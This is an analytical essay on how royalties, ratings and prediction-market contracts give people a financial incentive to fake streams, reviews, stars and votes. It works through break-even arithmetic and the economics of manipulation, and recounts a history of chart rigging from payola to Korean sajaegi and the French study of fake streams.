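# Public Metrics as Financial Stakes: How Money Gives AI-Generated Fake Activity an Incentive

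## How money gets attached to a public count, and when faking it pays

A public metric is a published count or score that outsiders use as a sign of popularity or quality. Examples include a song's stream count, a software project's stars, a restaurant's average rating and the votes behind a ranking of AI models. On most sites, almost anyone with an account can add to these numbers, which makes them both informative and easy to falsify.

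Fake activity means streams, reviews, stars, posts or votes that do not come from a person acting on real interest. Much of it comes from bots, which are accounts or programs that act automatically but that a site counts as people. Computer scientists use the term Sybil attack when one actor poses as many people in a system that counts people. People can also produce fake activity by hand, for example by taking five dollars to write a review praising a blender they have never used.

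Faking a count costs at least a little, so people tend to do it where a high number brings in money. More money now depends on such numbers than before. Music services pay royalties by the stream, shoppers and investors rely on ratings, and traders can buy contracts whose value depends on which song tops a chart. Whether a fake is worth its cost is a fairly simple calculation, and generative AI changes several of the figures in it.

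### Four links between a count and money

The simplest way to attach money to a count is to pay for each unit. Streaming services typically pay royalties from a pro-rata royalty pool, a fixed sum shared among rights holders in proportion to their streams. If the pool holds *R* dollars and all songs together drew *S* streams, a holder whose songs drew *s* streams receives *R* × *s* / *S*. Because any one holder's streams are a tiny fraction of *S*, each extra stream earns very nearly *R* / *S*, whether it is the first or the millionth. A reward like this, which grows by about the same amount with each extra unit of activity, is a linear payoff. Since the pool is fixed, fake streams take money from the other rights holders without changing the total the service pays.

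Reviews and chart places bring in money indirectly, through sales. How much a shop earns from a five-star rating depends on how many customers choose the shop because of it. A place in a music chart brings in money by putting a song in front of people who would not otherwise have heard it.

The path from a public count to money is longer still for funding and reputation. GitHub, a site where programmers publish and share code, lets users give a project a star, and a project with many stars looks worth hiring for or investing in. Arena, a public site formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, ranks AI models by users' votes between two anonymous answers, and a high rank helps a developer win customers and press coverage. In both cases, somebody has to read the number and make a decision before any money moves. That person may also look at other evidence, which limits what a fake can achieve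 on its own.

Some contracts pay out based on the public count itself, so the payment doesn't depend on anyone seeing the count and acting on it. These contracts trade on prediction markets, which are exchanges where people trade contracts whose value depends on a future event. Kalshi and Polymarket are the two biggest. They usually trade event contracts, which typically pay one dollar if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of 5 cents corresponds roughly to a 5% chance. Each contract names a resolution source, the page or dataset that decides its outcome. At settlement, the exchange determines the outcome and pays the holders of winning contracts. If the contract asks which song will top a Spotify chart, the resolution source is a public count of streams.

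A trader in such a contract need not have written the song or own it. A counter can also become a resolution source without the platform's consent or knowledge, as Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target* warned site owners. Castle sells bot detection and has a reason to press the point, but it follows from how the contracts work. One organisation therefore keeps the count while another pays out on it. A music service that finds fake streams can withhold the royalties, but an exchange may have paid its winners already, or may decide that its rules oblige it to pay. According to Garbage Day's newsletter report *Spotify And Kalshi Are Fighting Over Whether Malcolm Todd Has Fans*, Kalshi paid out on Todd's song "Earrings", from whose total Spotify removed about half a million fake streams, although nobody had hard evidence that traders were behind them.

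These event contracts have a threshold payoff, meaning they pay only if a count passes a set line or a rival's count. A bet that a song will reach first place pays nothing if the song falls one stream short, and nothing extra if it wins by a million. The other links between money and counts combine thresholds, such as a chart's number one spot or a leaderboard's top ten, with rewards that rise gradually, while event contracts have only the threshold.

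### Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and the faker

Long before streaming, social scientists noticed that numbers become unreliable once something depends on them. The best-known statement of this comes from the British economist Charles Goodhart, who recalled its origin in *Whither Now?* (Goodhart, 1997). Around 1970, he and his colleagues at the Bank of England estimated how much money people in Britain would hold at given incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank used it as one argument for dropping its direct limits on bank lending. In 1972 and 1973 broad money, which included interest-bearing deposits, grew far faster than the estimates predicted, while a narrower measure behaved as expected. The same kind of relationship was failing in most developed countries, and it almost always failed worst for whichever measure the central bank had picked as its preferred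 indicator.

Goodhart made the observation in what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia. He wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". He later put it a little less cautiously, writing that when a government tries to rely on an observed statistical regularity for control, "that regularity will collapse".

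In one detail of the British episode that comes close to the modern problem, banks competed so hard for deposits that some well-placed borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and putting the money straight back on deposit. Each round trip raised the measured money supply, although nobody had spent or saved anything more. The borrowers did this to earn the difference in interest rates, not to mislead the Bank of England.

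The American psychologist Donald Campbell stated a similar law that explicitly mentions corruption. The more people use a quantitative social indicator for making decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the processes it was meant to monitor. Campbell's example was Chicago, where people trusted the census and suspected the vote count, even though the vote count had elaborate precautions and the census had very few. Campbell thought they were right, because votes had long decided who got jobs, money and power, while the census had until recently decided almost nothing. Similarly, a weakly guarded count of streams or stars can stay accurate for years if nothing depends on it, but a contract that ties money to the count immediately gives people a reason to fake it.

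Neither law distinguishes a metric that misleads because people pursued it too eagerly from one that somebody falsified. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the cases into four variants, three of which need no opponent. In the regressional variant, the metric equals the real goal plus random noise, so the highest score, such as that of last week's number one song, is partly luck. In the extremal variant, the metric tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not at extreme values. In the causal variant, someone using the metric to steer intervenes in a way that breaks its connection to the goal. Even if every stream in a chart came from a listener, the chart can still be a poor guide to which song people will care about in a year.

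The adversarial variant needs an opponent, an agent whose goals differ from those of whoever relies on the metric. Faking is one example, but not the only one. A songwriter who keeps songs short to collect more plays also has different goals from the streaming service, and may well make the count less meaningful, but people really do listen to the short songs. The faker uses what Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, which changes the metric without changing anything it was supposed to reflect. This difference matters a lot in practice. A service can deal with short songs by counting minutes instead of plays, but that change achieves much less against a faker, who can fake minutes too.

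Manheim and Garrabrant also divide the adversarial cases by where the agent's motive comes from. In a cobra effect, the person relying on the metric creates the motive by paying based on it, and the agent then increases some cause of the metric that nobody had thought to watch. The name comes from a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. Royalties fit this pattern, with automated listening as the unwatched cause. In the other case, the agent has purposes that the person relying on the metric does not know about. Event contracts fit this case, since a music service that does not know about a contract on its chart did not create the motive and cannot remove it by changing what it pays.

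### When faking pays

Whatever the link, a faker who cares only about money faces the same sum:

expected profit = *p* × *V* − *c* × *g* − *F*

Here *V* is the payoff and *p* is the probability that the count moves far enough and the payout then stands. The cost is the price *c* of one fake unit times the gap *g*, the number of units needed. *F* is the expected penalty, which is the chance of getting caught times the resulting loss, such as a fine, a closed account or a ruined reputation. If the faker has to buy something to collect, such as event contracts, the costs also include its price.

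In a hypothetical example, a song is 500,000 streams behind the leader shortly before a chart closes. Fake streams cost $0.002 each, so closing the gap costs $1,000. Event contracts on the song reaching number one sell for 5 cents and pay $1 if it does. A trader buys 20,000 of them for another $1,000. The trader has spent $2,000 for a possible $20,000, so the scheme breaks even at a 10% chance of success, ignoring any penalty.

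With a 5% chance of winning, the contracts alone would break even on average. To be profitable on average, the $1,000 of streams has to raise that chance by more than five percentage points, a small increase for a purchase meant to take the song to first place. If the streams raise the chance to 50%, the expected profit is $8,000.

Suppose the faker had no contracts and sent the same streams to a song they owned, earning royalties of half a cent per stream. The streams would bring in $2,500, a profit of $1,500 if the service detected none of them. The scheme would lose money if the service paid royalties on fewer than 40% of the streams. So 500,000 fake streams are worth eight times as much to someone holding the contracts as to someone collecting royalties.

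Linear and threshold payoffs also reward different behaviour. Under a linear payoff, the gap doesn't matter. The scheme is worth repeating at any scale as long as a fake unit earns more, on average, than it costs, and a careful faker will spread the activity thinly over many items so that none stands out. A threshold payoff concentrates the activity on one item near one deadline. Closing nine-tenths of the gap earns nothing, and the gap may widen because the rival song is still collecting streams and may have backers of its own. The resulting burst is easier to see, but it has to go unnoticed for only a short time.

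The contract scheme therefore takes a stronger filter to make unprofitable than the royalty scheme does. Suppose the service removes a fixed share of fake streams before it publishes the count, and the faker knows the share and buys enough extra streams to make up for it. In the invented example, removing 60% of the fakes is enough to wipe out the royalty profit. The contract scheme would remain profitable until the service removed about 95%, assuming that closing the gap guaranteed a win.

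Real profits are also lower because somebody has to sell those 20,000 contracts, and many event contracts trade thinly. *Different Markets* (2026), a legal paper comparing prediction markets with securities markets, notes that people who want to hedge a risk still use ordinary options and futures because prediction markets lack liquidity. In a thin market a large buy order raises the price, so the first contracts might cost 5 cents and the last 30. The rising price also draws other traders' attention to the song. Exchanges can also limit how many contracts one trader may hold. These limits hurt a faker more than an ordinary bettor, because closing the gap costs the same however small the bet is.

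| Change to the invented example | Outlay | Payout if it works | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2,000 | $20,000 | 10% |
| Buying pushes the average price to 15 cents | $4,000 | $20,000 | 20% |
| The exchange allows only 5,000 contracts | $1,250 | $5,000 | 25% |
| The exchange allows only 1,000 contracts | $1,050 | $1,000 | none; it loses even when it works |
| A filter removes 40% of fakes and the faker buys more | $2,667 | $20,000 | 13% |
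| Fake streams cost half as much | $1,500 | $20,000 | 7.5% |
| Royalties at half a cent in place of contracts | $1,000 | $2,500 | 40% |

How well a position limit works depends on how well the exchange can identify its traders. One person using twenty accounts, whether their own or their friends', can hold twenty times the limit. This is a Sybil attack on the exchange, in addition to the one on the chart. A faker can also hold contracts on the same song at more than one exchange and pay for the streams only once.

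The expected penalty also varies by link. Garbage Day points out that the law punishes fake streams far more harshly than fake likes or followers, and cites a 2024 Danish case that ended in prison time and large fines. *p* depends partly on the exchange, because an exchange that waits before paying gives the platform time to correct its count.

The best measured case involves a price instead of the stream count in the invented example. Polymarket offers contracts on whether Bitcoin will go up or down over the next five minutes, and anyone with enough money can influence the outcome by trading Bitcoin itself just before the close. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, found that after the contract launched, trading in Bitcoin spiked at settlement time and the price then swung back. The spike was nearly four times as large when the contract was still near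 50 cents, with the result in doubt, as when the result was already clear. The cost term implies this difference, because a small gap is cheap to close.

Accounts of the money involved disagree. Unchained, a crypto news outlet, reported that 821 of roughly 243,000 traders together took $8.2 million in the cycles that showed the pattern and broke even in the rest. Singapore Management University, where Yu teaches, put the amount that passed from ordinary participants to more sophisticated ones at about $1.28 million. Even the larger figure averages about $10,000 for each of the 821 traders, which is worth having but small beside the tens of millions of dollars traded in these contracts every day.

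### Changing the event and changing the price

Economists studied cheating in prediction markets well before the current exchanges existed, and they distinguished two kinds. Outcome manipulation means changing the event or the resolution source so that a contract pays. Price manipulation means moving a contract's market price without changing what it will pay. In *What a shock*, the music writer Cross recounts a French case of outcome manipulation. Somebody aimed a hair dryer at the sensor of an official weather station, the reading rose four degrees in twelve minutes, and a Polymarket bet on the temperature paid €25,000. Buying fake streams to win a contract on a music chart is also outcome manipulation.

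The first formal analysis of outcome manipulation came from Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007), in *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*. Firms such as Google and Hewlett-Packard were then running internal markets on questions like whether a project would finish on time, and the traders were often the people doing the project. In the model each trader starts with an opinion about the project's chances and gets some private information. Each then chooses two things, how much to bet and how hard to push the outcome up or down. Pushing is costly, and each further push costs more than the last. The pushes enter everyone's estimate in the same way as evidence does:

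log-odds of success = prior log-odds + evidence from all traders' information + sum of all traders' pushes

The first result is that a trader pushes towards success if and only if they hold a net bet on it. A higher probability of success is worth something only to a person who will be richer if it happens, and the trader keeps pushing until the last bit of effort costs as much as the added probability is worth to them. The bet is enough of a motive, even if the trader has no ill will towards the firm.

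The second result is that when traders on both sides do this, optimists work to finish the project and pessimists work to delay it, so their efforts partly cancel and the cancelled effort is wasted. They rarely cancel exactly. In a version with two equally cautious traders, Ottaviani and Sørensen show that the one whose belief is closer to even odds works harder, because effort changes a probability most near 50%. Raising the log-odds by 0.5 takes a 50% chance to about 62%, but a 5% chance only to about 8%. When the market price implies that success is unlikely, the optimist is closer to even odds, so the net effect is to raise the chance of success somewhat.

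The spikes in Bitcoin trading fit the model, since they cluster where the contract trades near 50 cents. The invented song does not, because its faker bets on a 5-cent long shot. The difference comes from the cost of influencing the outcome. In the model, each additional push costs more, and no amount of pushing makes the event certain. Fake streams sell at a roughly flat price, and a chart shows everyone how far behind a song is. Where both conditions hold, a single purchase of streams can be enough to make a long shot win, and long shots have the cheapest contracts.

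Ottaviani and Sørensen also assume that traders take the market price as given, which they call "perhaps unrealistic". A faker buying 20,000 contracts in a thin market would move the price, so the model leaves out one of the main limits on the scheme. It also assumes everyone knows that all traders can influence the outcome, but most of the people who decide a public count are listeners who have never heard of the contract. *Trading On A Rigged Game*, a later paper by Chakraborty and Das, models a market in which some of the people who determine the outcome may not trade. The kind of equilibrium the market reaches depends on how likely they are to trade.

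A different line of work holds that manipulators can make a market more accurate. Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, considered a manipulator who wants the price itself to be high or low, perhaps because a government will consult it when choosing a policy. They used a standard type of model in which the price responds to the total of everyone's orders, so no one can tell an informed order from a random one. The manipulator has a target price and is less satisfied the further the actual price is from it.

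If the other traders do not know the manipulator's target, its average level has no effect on prices, because they expect some push and discount it. The unpredictable part of the push acts like random trading, which well-informed traders profit from. More random trading makes gathering information more profitable, so more traders do it, and the average price can end up more accurate than it would be with no manipulator.

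Hanson makes this argument more plainly in *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias that answers a worry that oil and coal interests would corrupt a market on climate change. He grants that a particular manipulator's purchase raises the price at that moment, other things equal. His claim is about the average effect of all the manipulators who might turn up, since the prospect of their money attracts people who expect to win it. He cites laboratory experiments and field data in support, but says the argument is no "absolute guarantee".

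The experiments do not all agree. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) found in the laboratory that manipulators with enough money can destroy a market's ability to give informative prices. Correcting a manipulated price takes informed traders with the funds to bet against the manipulator, and a small market may not have them. *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* found in its experiments that suspicion can also do harm. Managers who suspected manipulation made too little use of the market's information and chose worse policies, even when nobody had manipulated anything.

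Even if Hanson and Oprea are entirely right about prices, their argument doesn't apply to fake streams, because it assumes that the manipulator doesn't change the outcome. Say a song has a 5% chance of reaching number one without fake streams, and a manipulator buys contracts until the price reaches 30 cents. An informed trader sells at 30 cents, the song usually falls short, and the manipulator loses 30 cents on every contract. Now say the manipulator buys quietly at 5 cents instead, then adds 500,000 fake streams that take the song to number one. The informed trader who sold at 5 cents owes a dollar per contract, despite being right about what people were listening to. Accurate information about the song's popularity can now lose a trader money, and the useful information is about who is buying streams.

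Traders who suspect this will stop selling cheaply or will buy alongside the faker, and the price will rise towards the outcome the fakes produce. The price is then an accurate forecast of what the resolution source will show, but no longer of what people like. Hanson's chapter in Hahn and Tetlock's *Information Markets* discusses manipulation and sabotage under separate headings.

The two kinds of manipulator also have different motives. Hanson and Oprea's manipulator is willing to lose money on the contracts to gain something else, so a market where they lose it quickly is a fair deterrent, and market depth protects the price against them. An outcome manipulator wants the contract's own payout, and a deeper market raises *V* for them by supplying more contracts at a low price.

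Traders can also use fake activity to manipulate a contract's price. A burst of fake streams too small to put a song at the top of the chart may still persuade other traders that the song is rising, which raises the contract's price without changing what it will eventually pay. Hanson and Oprea's mechanism does apply here to some extent, since a trader who recognises the streams as fake can profit by selling.

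### Where AI enters the sum

Generative AI changes when faking a public count is profitable, and the size of the change depends on how money is attached to the count. Manheim and Garrabrant made the general point in 2018 that how much a Goodhart effect matters depends on how much optimising power people direct at the metric, and that AI adds to that power.

Cheaper content lowers *c* when the faker has to supply content for the fake activity. A royalty scheme requires songs that the faker owns. Garbage Day recounts that one man used a bot farm to stream his own AI-generated songs billions of times before his fraud conviction in March 2026. Fake reviews each need different text. A scheme to win a chart contract gains little from cheaper content, because someone else has already recorded the song.

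Cheaper accounts matter for every link. The labour in a Sybil attack is in making each false person believable, with a profile, a history and answers for moderators and other users. Language models can supply all of these for very little money. They don't reduce physical costs, such as the phone numbers and devices that some sites require, so *c* falls by less on those sites.

AI can also move a contract's price without changing the count. *Manufactured Odds* (2026), by Alethea, another firm with a commercial interest in the threat, describes networks of AI-generated content whose stories about companies, tied to active markets, can spread faster than official corrections. If a false story doesn't change the event itself, it manipulates only the price, and the defence is again a trader who knows the story is false and has money to bet.

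More human-like behaviour affects both *p* and *F*, because activity that resembles a real listener's is more likely to survive the platform's filters and less likely to lead to a penalty. For event contracts, this matters far more than cheaper fake streams. In the invented example, halving the price of fake streams lowers the chance of success needed to break even only from 10% to 7.5%, because half the outlay goes on contracts. Raising the chance of success from 10% to 50% increases the expected profit from zero to $8,000. Royalty fraud is more sensitive to cost, and the same halving lowers its break-even point from 40% of streams surviving to 20%.

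## How music charts were rigged before generative AI

Music charts have a long history of fraud, nearly all of it from before software could pass for a listener. A high chart position brought airplay, shop orders and television bookings, so those who would share in the extra sales, mostly record companies and managers, had a reason to cheat. Chart compilers changed their methods several times in response, but they rarely uncovered the cheating themselves. In Britain, the chairman of the trade body that policed the chart also ran a company accused of rigging it.

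### Paying for airplay

Payola is an undisclosed payment for broadcasting material, typically from a record company to a disc jockey. Maloney's *Payola*, a set of economics lecture notes that draws on a 1979 study by Ronald Coase, traces the practice back well before radio. In the 1800s the London publisher Novello had family members sing the songs it sold as sheet music. The big American publishers joined an association against such payments in 1916. A federal rule outlawed the payments in 1933, until the courts found the underlying law unconstitutional. A union of song promoters later tried fining publishers who paid, but by 1944 the promoters were making the payments with their own money.

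Payola could distort charts because the Hot 100, the main singles chart of the American trade magazine Billboard, counted radio play as well as sales from its start in 1958. According to Osborne's academic history of chart manipulation, *At the Sign of the Swingin' Symbol*, this made radio stations the main target for anyone trying to push a record up the chart. Paid plays were real broadcasts to real listeners, but they hid why the disc jockey had picked the record.

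According to Macmillan's textbook chapter *Battles in Rock and Roll*, the Chicago disc jockey Phil Lind broadcast secretly taped conversations in 1959 in which a small label's representative acknowledged paying $22,000 to get a record on the air, and Lind needed police protection after threats to his life. The magazine Performing Songwriter instead reports that Lind confessed to taking the money himself. That November, a New York prosecutor served a grand jury subpoena on Alan Freed, one of the country's best-known disc jockeys, and a House of Representatives subcommittee prepared to move its inquiry to New York (Television Digest, 1959). According to Performing Songwriter, 335 disc jockeys admitted to the subcommittee that they had received over $263,000 in "consulting fees", an average of less than $800 each. Further hearings opened on 8 February 1960 with nearly 20 witnesses under subpoena,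 according to the trade magazine Broadcasting. Freed admitted taking payments but saw nothing illegal in them, and his career soon ended. Dick Clark, the host of American Bandstand, did not admit to taking any, and his career continued.

Congress then outlawed payola in the Communications Act Amendments of 1960, whose background EBSCO describes. Maloney doubts that payola had done much harm, because disc jockeys earned more, in both salary and payola, if listeners trusted their taste, and playing bad records for money would have driven their audience away. Record companies would also tend to spend most on the records they expected to succeed. Station owners knew about the payments and apparently didn't object, while most of the lobbying for a ban came from the recording side. Maloney notes that four big companies' share of Billboard's top ten hits had fallen from 78% in 1948–55 to 34% in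 1959, which gave them a reason to dislike a practice that helped newcomers. This defence of payola is fair for listeners, who could change the station, but weaker for shops that ordered stock by the Hot 100 and couldn't tell which plays somebody had bought.

### Shops that reported their own sales

The sales half of the chart was easier to corrupt. Billboard's staff telephoned selected record shops, each of which ranked its 30 best sellers and then named a few more titles that were selling "strong" or "good". Geoff Mayfield, who worked on the charts, told The Ringer (2021) that the shops gave no sales figures. So a label only had to win over whoever answered the phone. The head of the rap label Tommy Boy recalled that the major companies gave shops refrigerators and microwaves in exchange for reports, and in the Los Angeles Times' *Billboard Redefines What's a Hit Record* (1991), Mayfield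 mentioned television sets and free holidays. The band manager Jim Guerinot told the Los Angeles Times (2001) that record companies would agree among themselves who got number one each week.

British compilers worked from a panel of shops too. The New Musical Express published the first chart in 1952 after asking 25 retailers what was selling. From 1969 the British Market Research Bureau compiled an official chart from about 7% of the country's record shops. Assuming those shops were of average size, one copy bought in them moved the chart as much as about fourteen copies spread across all shops. The panel was supposed to be secret, but the record business knew which shops were on it. Osborne describes companies bribing the shops with cash, gifts and free stock, and paying people to buy the records there. Agents working for the manager Don Arden got shops to raise the sales figures for his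 acts and lower those of his rivals.

The radio producer Phil Swaren argued that few records became massive hits this way, because the public would not buy a record it disliked. Arden's son agreed that his father never pushed a record very far, but said this was because a record eventually had to sell on its own and too big a push would look suspicious. A small push was enough, because broadcasters and shops gave far more attention to records in the Top 40. The threshold for a payoff was therefore low. Even a record at number 39 got played on the radio, and it could then rise on real sales if the public liked the song.

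The Daily Mirror and the television programme World in Action eventually investigated chart rigging. Music Week (1980), the trade paper that published the chart, reported the programme's allegations in August. A former salesman for the record company WEA said he would ask a shop for the diary in which it recorded sales, take it into the back room and add ticks. According to the programme, a single by the group Shy had entered the chart when dealers nationally had ordered only 82 copies from WEA. WEA's managing director, John Fruin, also chaired the British Phonographic Industry (BPI), the trade body responsible for policing the chart, and said he strongly supported its code of conduct. The BPI denied that rigging was widespread, but a committee of enquiry followed. In November, the man who told BPI members that the report was available said in Music Week (1980) that he did not think it would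 "by itself achieve anything".

Gallup, the polling company that took over the British chart, extended its panel to about 500 shops in 1987 and gave them barcode scanners, but record companies kept targeting those shops. According to The Independent, the BPI fined London Records £50,000 in 1991 for rigging sales of records by the band The High, and later fined two more labels £30,000 each over irregular sales patterns. The managing director of one of those two labels resigned as the BPI's public relations chairman.

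### Scanned sales, 1991

In the United States, the change came from a company that wanted to sell better data. SoundScan, founded by the music industry veteran Michael Shalett and the pollster Michael Fine, collected sales directly from shops' barcode scanners. Billboard had hoped to do this itself, and it could not agree on a price with SoundScan. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that by January 1991, six retail chains with perhaps 24% of the country's record sales had signed with SoundScan and stopped reporting to Billboard. On 25 May, Billboard switched its album chart to SoundScan's data. Its editor in chief, Timothy White, later acknowledged that the old system "was subject to manipulation, and that people abused it".

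On the new chart, Garth Brooks's country album *No Fences*, already nine months old, jumped to number four, and an album by the rock band Fishbone dropped from 49 to 182. The number of country albums on the chart rose from 20 to 34 in a week.

Fraud does not explain all of this. Mayfield thought that many shop clerks had listed country records on the country sheet and left them off the pop one. The scanned data was harder to influence with bribes, but it was also biased, since it covered only about 40% of American record sales and came from big chains. Critics said that it favoured the Midwest, where country sold well, and left out the independent shops where new acts got their start. The distribution group that included Warner Brothers made the sharpest attack, writing in a memo that "in its present form, the chart has no value". The group had an obvious interest, since more than a dozen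 of its newer artists had just vanished from the chart, but the objection to the sample was reasonable, and SoundScan planned to add about 300 independent shops. Britain's shop panel also missed some sales, particularly of reggae and Asian records that sold mainly in specialist shops.

Billboard kept using the old shop reports for its Hot 100 for some months, so the chart can be roughly compared with Billboard's charts of scanned sales and monitored airplay. The Los Angeles Times' *Hype, Hokey-Pokey and the Hot 100* found that a Michael Bolton single ranked 49th in scanned sales and 15th in airplay, but 9th on the Hot 100. A Rod Stewart single ranked 45th in scanned sales, 24th in airplay and 10th on the Hot 100. These gaps don't prove rigging. A song can fairly rank higher on a combined chart than on either part, because the songs above it on one may do badly on the other, and the Hot 100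 also drew on different shops and more radio stations. But Billboard's chart director, Michael Ellis, conceded that labels could still pay shop staff for high rankings and said of the shops, "We can't audit their sales reports". He said he wanted honest charts, but "we don't want to do anything to hurt the industry either".

Scanners did not end the cheating. The chart historian Chris Molanphy told The Ringer that somebody could pay a shop worker to scan the same CD over and over after closing time. SoundScan threw out data from shops with implausible sales of one artist, so a label had to spread its fake sales over many shops to avoid detection, which raised the cost of each chart place gained.

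### Formats, discounts and bundles

Labels could also raise a single's chart position with real sales. In Britain they issued the same single in many versions, knowing that some devoted fans would buy them all. Frankie Goes to Hollywood's "Two Tribes" spent nine weeks at number one in 1984 partly because new twelve-inch versions kept appearing, and some singles eventually came out in ten or more editions. The chart's rules capped the number of eligible formats at five in 1991, then four, then three in 1994.

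Labels turned to discounts instead. They gave radio stations a single well before release, then sold it at about half price in its first weeks, often at a loss, so that all the fans bought it at once. In 2000 the British chart had 43 different number ones, and all of them entered at the top. In 2005 a reissued Elvis Presley single reached number one with 20,463 sales, while number ones in the 1980s had regularly sold ten times as many. Each sale was genuine, but a song's chart position now reflected the label's timing more than how many people liked the song.

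Both countries added downloads to their singles charts in 2005. Downloads were rarely discounted and never came with a free gift, so the old tactics became much less effective. On the American album chart, companies turned to bundles, which combined an album with a concert ticket or merchandise and counted as an album sale. The Ringer calls bundling an "industry scourge" that Billboard has worked hard to curtail. A software company's blog post, Glitch's *Bundle Up*, describes how fans of the K-pop group SuperM celebrated its number one album despite the controversy. It also notes that the chart now counts "album-equivalent units" rather than simply sales, and that Billboard decides how much each kind of listening and buying is worth.

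British compilers also had to decide how many streams should count as one sale. When they added streams to the singles chart in 2014, they chose 100, which roughly matched the royalties. They raised the figure to 150 in 2017, and in 2018 they set it at 100 for paying subscribers and 600 for free, advertising-funded listening. The aim was to reflect income, but anyone faking streams through free accounts then needed six times as many as someone using paid accounts to add the same number of chart sales.

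### Tidal and the altered logs

Streaming services count every play themselves, so nobody can rig the count by bribing a shop assistant, but outsiders have to trust the service's own records. According to Gizmodo's *Report Alleges Tidal Faked Streaming Numbers for Beyoncé and Kanye West Albums*, Tidal, a streaming service owned by the rapper Jay-Z, claimed in 2016 that West's *The Life of Pablo* had 250 million streams in ten days and Beyoncé's *Lemonade* had 306 million in fifteen. Tidal had about three million users. If a stream is one play of one song, each user would have had to play more than eight songs from West's album every day on average, which is hard to believe. The Next Web (2018) put it at the entire album eight times a day, which is too high on that definition of a stream.

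According to Engadget (2018), the Norwegian business newspaper Dagens Næringsliv obtained a hard drive of Tidal's play data, including times, song titles, user IDs and country codes, and gave it to the Norwegian University of Science and Technology to analyse. Researchers there found more than 320 million false plays, affecting over 1.7 million users' accounts. In their 74-page report, quoted by the Daily Dot, they found that the manipulation seemed to target "a very specific set of songs associated with two distinct albums". Somebody had apparently added plays to the logs of existing users. Filters that look for suspicious accounts would have had trouble catching these plays, because the accounts belonged to real customers.

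Tidal denied manipulating anything, said the data was incomplete and illegally obtained, and threatened legal action. The university's researchers stood by their findings, the Norwegian site News in English reported. Tidal also hired a security firm to look into a possible data breach (Jenkins, 2018, *Tidal Is Investigating a 'Potential Data Breach'*). A breach would explain how the newspaper got the logs, but not why they held the extra plays. If the data was genuine, the analysis is good evidence that somebody altered the logs, but much weaker evidence about who did it. West and Beyoncé both held stakes in Tidal, and false plays would have raised their royalties at the expense of other musicians. Norwegian artists' associations complained, and Norway's economic crime authority opened an investigation (Fortune, 2019). OCCRP's *Norway Grants Access to Docs in Probe of Jay-Z's Company* covers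 a later stage of the inquiry.

### Sajaegi in South Korea

Koreans use the word sajaegi, roughly "hoarding", for buying a place in the music charts. It was rumoured for years before anyone proved a case, and accusing people of it was risky. A court fined the singer Park Kyung five million won for defamation after he raised suspicions of chart manipulation, according to Lee Jung-yoon in *Singer Park Kyung fined 5 million won*. In November 2021 police sent prosecutors the case of the head of Milagro, then the agency of the singer Youngtak. Lee Gwan-joo reported in *First Detection of Rumored 'Eumwon Sajagi'* that this was the first time the authorities had caught anyone for sajaegi.

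In May 2024 prosecutors indicted 11 people from agencies and publicity firms for playing 15 songs 1,727,985 times on the main Korean music sites between December 2018 and December 2019, according to Asia Economy's *'Music Chart Manipulation'... Former Agency CEO Youngtak and 11 Others Indicted*. Brokers found the clients. To get round the sites' defences, the operators ran more than 500 virtual PCs with many purchased internet addresses and logged in through multiple accounts, using 1,627 people's stolen personal details. They played each song about 115,000 times on average, but the total works out to only about three plays a day per stolen identity over the year. The real plays must have come in bursts, but this low average may help explain why the identities were worth stealing.

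In February 2025, a Seoul court sentenced the former CEO of Youngtak's agency to eight months in prison for manipulating music charts. Nine others received prison terms of six months to two years or suspended sentences. According to Asia Economy's *Former Agency CEO of Youngtak Accused of Music Chart Manipulation*, the court reasoned that rankings shape what people choose to hear, so false plays mislead consumers and take income from creators who did not cheat. Prosecutors cleared Youngtak. An artist's team may well have a reason to cheat that the artist doesn't know about.

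### The French count of fake streams

Individual scandals are weak evidence of how common fraud is. The most systematic early attempt to measure it was *Stream manipulation* (2023), a study by the Centre national de la musique, a public body that supports the music industry. The French culture minister commissioned the study at parliament's request, and it took more than 18 months. The centre's president, Thiellay (2023), called it the first of its kind in the world. Spotify, Deezer and Qobuz supplied data on French listening in 2021, but YouTube, Apple Music and Amazon Music were unable or unwilling to.

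| | Spotify | Deezer | Qobuz |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the service checks | tracks | user accounts | user accounts |
| Share of all streams it flagged as fake | 1.14% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| Share flagged among the top 10 tracks | 0.25% | 0.65% | 13.3% |
| Share flagged among the top 10,000 tracks | 0.23% | 0.98% | 2.8% |
| Part of all flagged streams outside the top 10,000 | 85.4% | 81.9% | 56.5% |

The centre estimated that between one and three billion French streams were fake. It warned against comparing or adding up the services' figures, because each service detects fraud differently. Deezer's higher share may reflect more fraud or stricter detection. The figures are also minimums, since they include only the fraud the services caught. Several people in the industry told the centre that a good deal went undetected.

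On Spotify and Deezer, more than 80% of the flagged streams went to tracks outside the top 10,000, which were far from charting. This fits an attempt to earn royalties, which grow with each stream, much better than an attempt to reach a chart, which brings a benefit only above a threshold. The centre describes hacked accounts looping tracks of 35 or 45 seconds, just over the 30 seconds needed for a stream to count. In data from Deezer's distributors, 22.5% of ambient music streams looked abnormal, compared with 1.1% of hip-hop streams. Large distributors with three-quarters of Deezer's streams accounted for less than 45% of its fake streams, which implies that nearly 6% of the remaining streams were fake. Generative AI later made it much easier to supply such tracks in bulk.

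There were also signs of chart fraud. Among Spotify's 10,000 most popular tracks, 96% of the fake streams went to new releases, where a strong first week matters most. On Qobuz, 13.3% of top-ten streams were flagged as fake, but the centre warns that checking accounts produces some false positives, so part of that share could come from enthusiastic listeners.

On Deezer, 54% of the flagged streams came from family plans, which cover several accounts with one subscription, and only 6% from the free-trial plan. The British chart's heavier discount on free streams would therefore have done little to stop this fraud. Since the first half of 2022, the Official Charts Company, which compiles the French chart, has checked daily data from the streaming services and removed abnormal activity before it counts towards chart places and gold or platinum awards.

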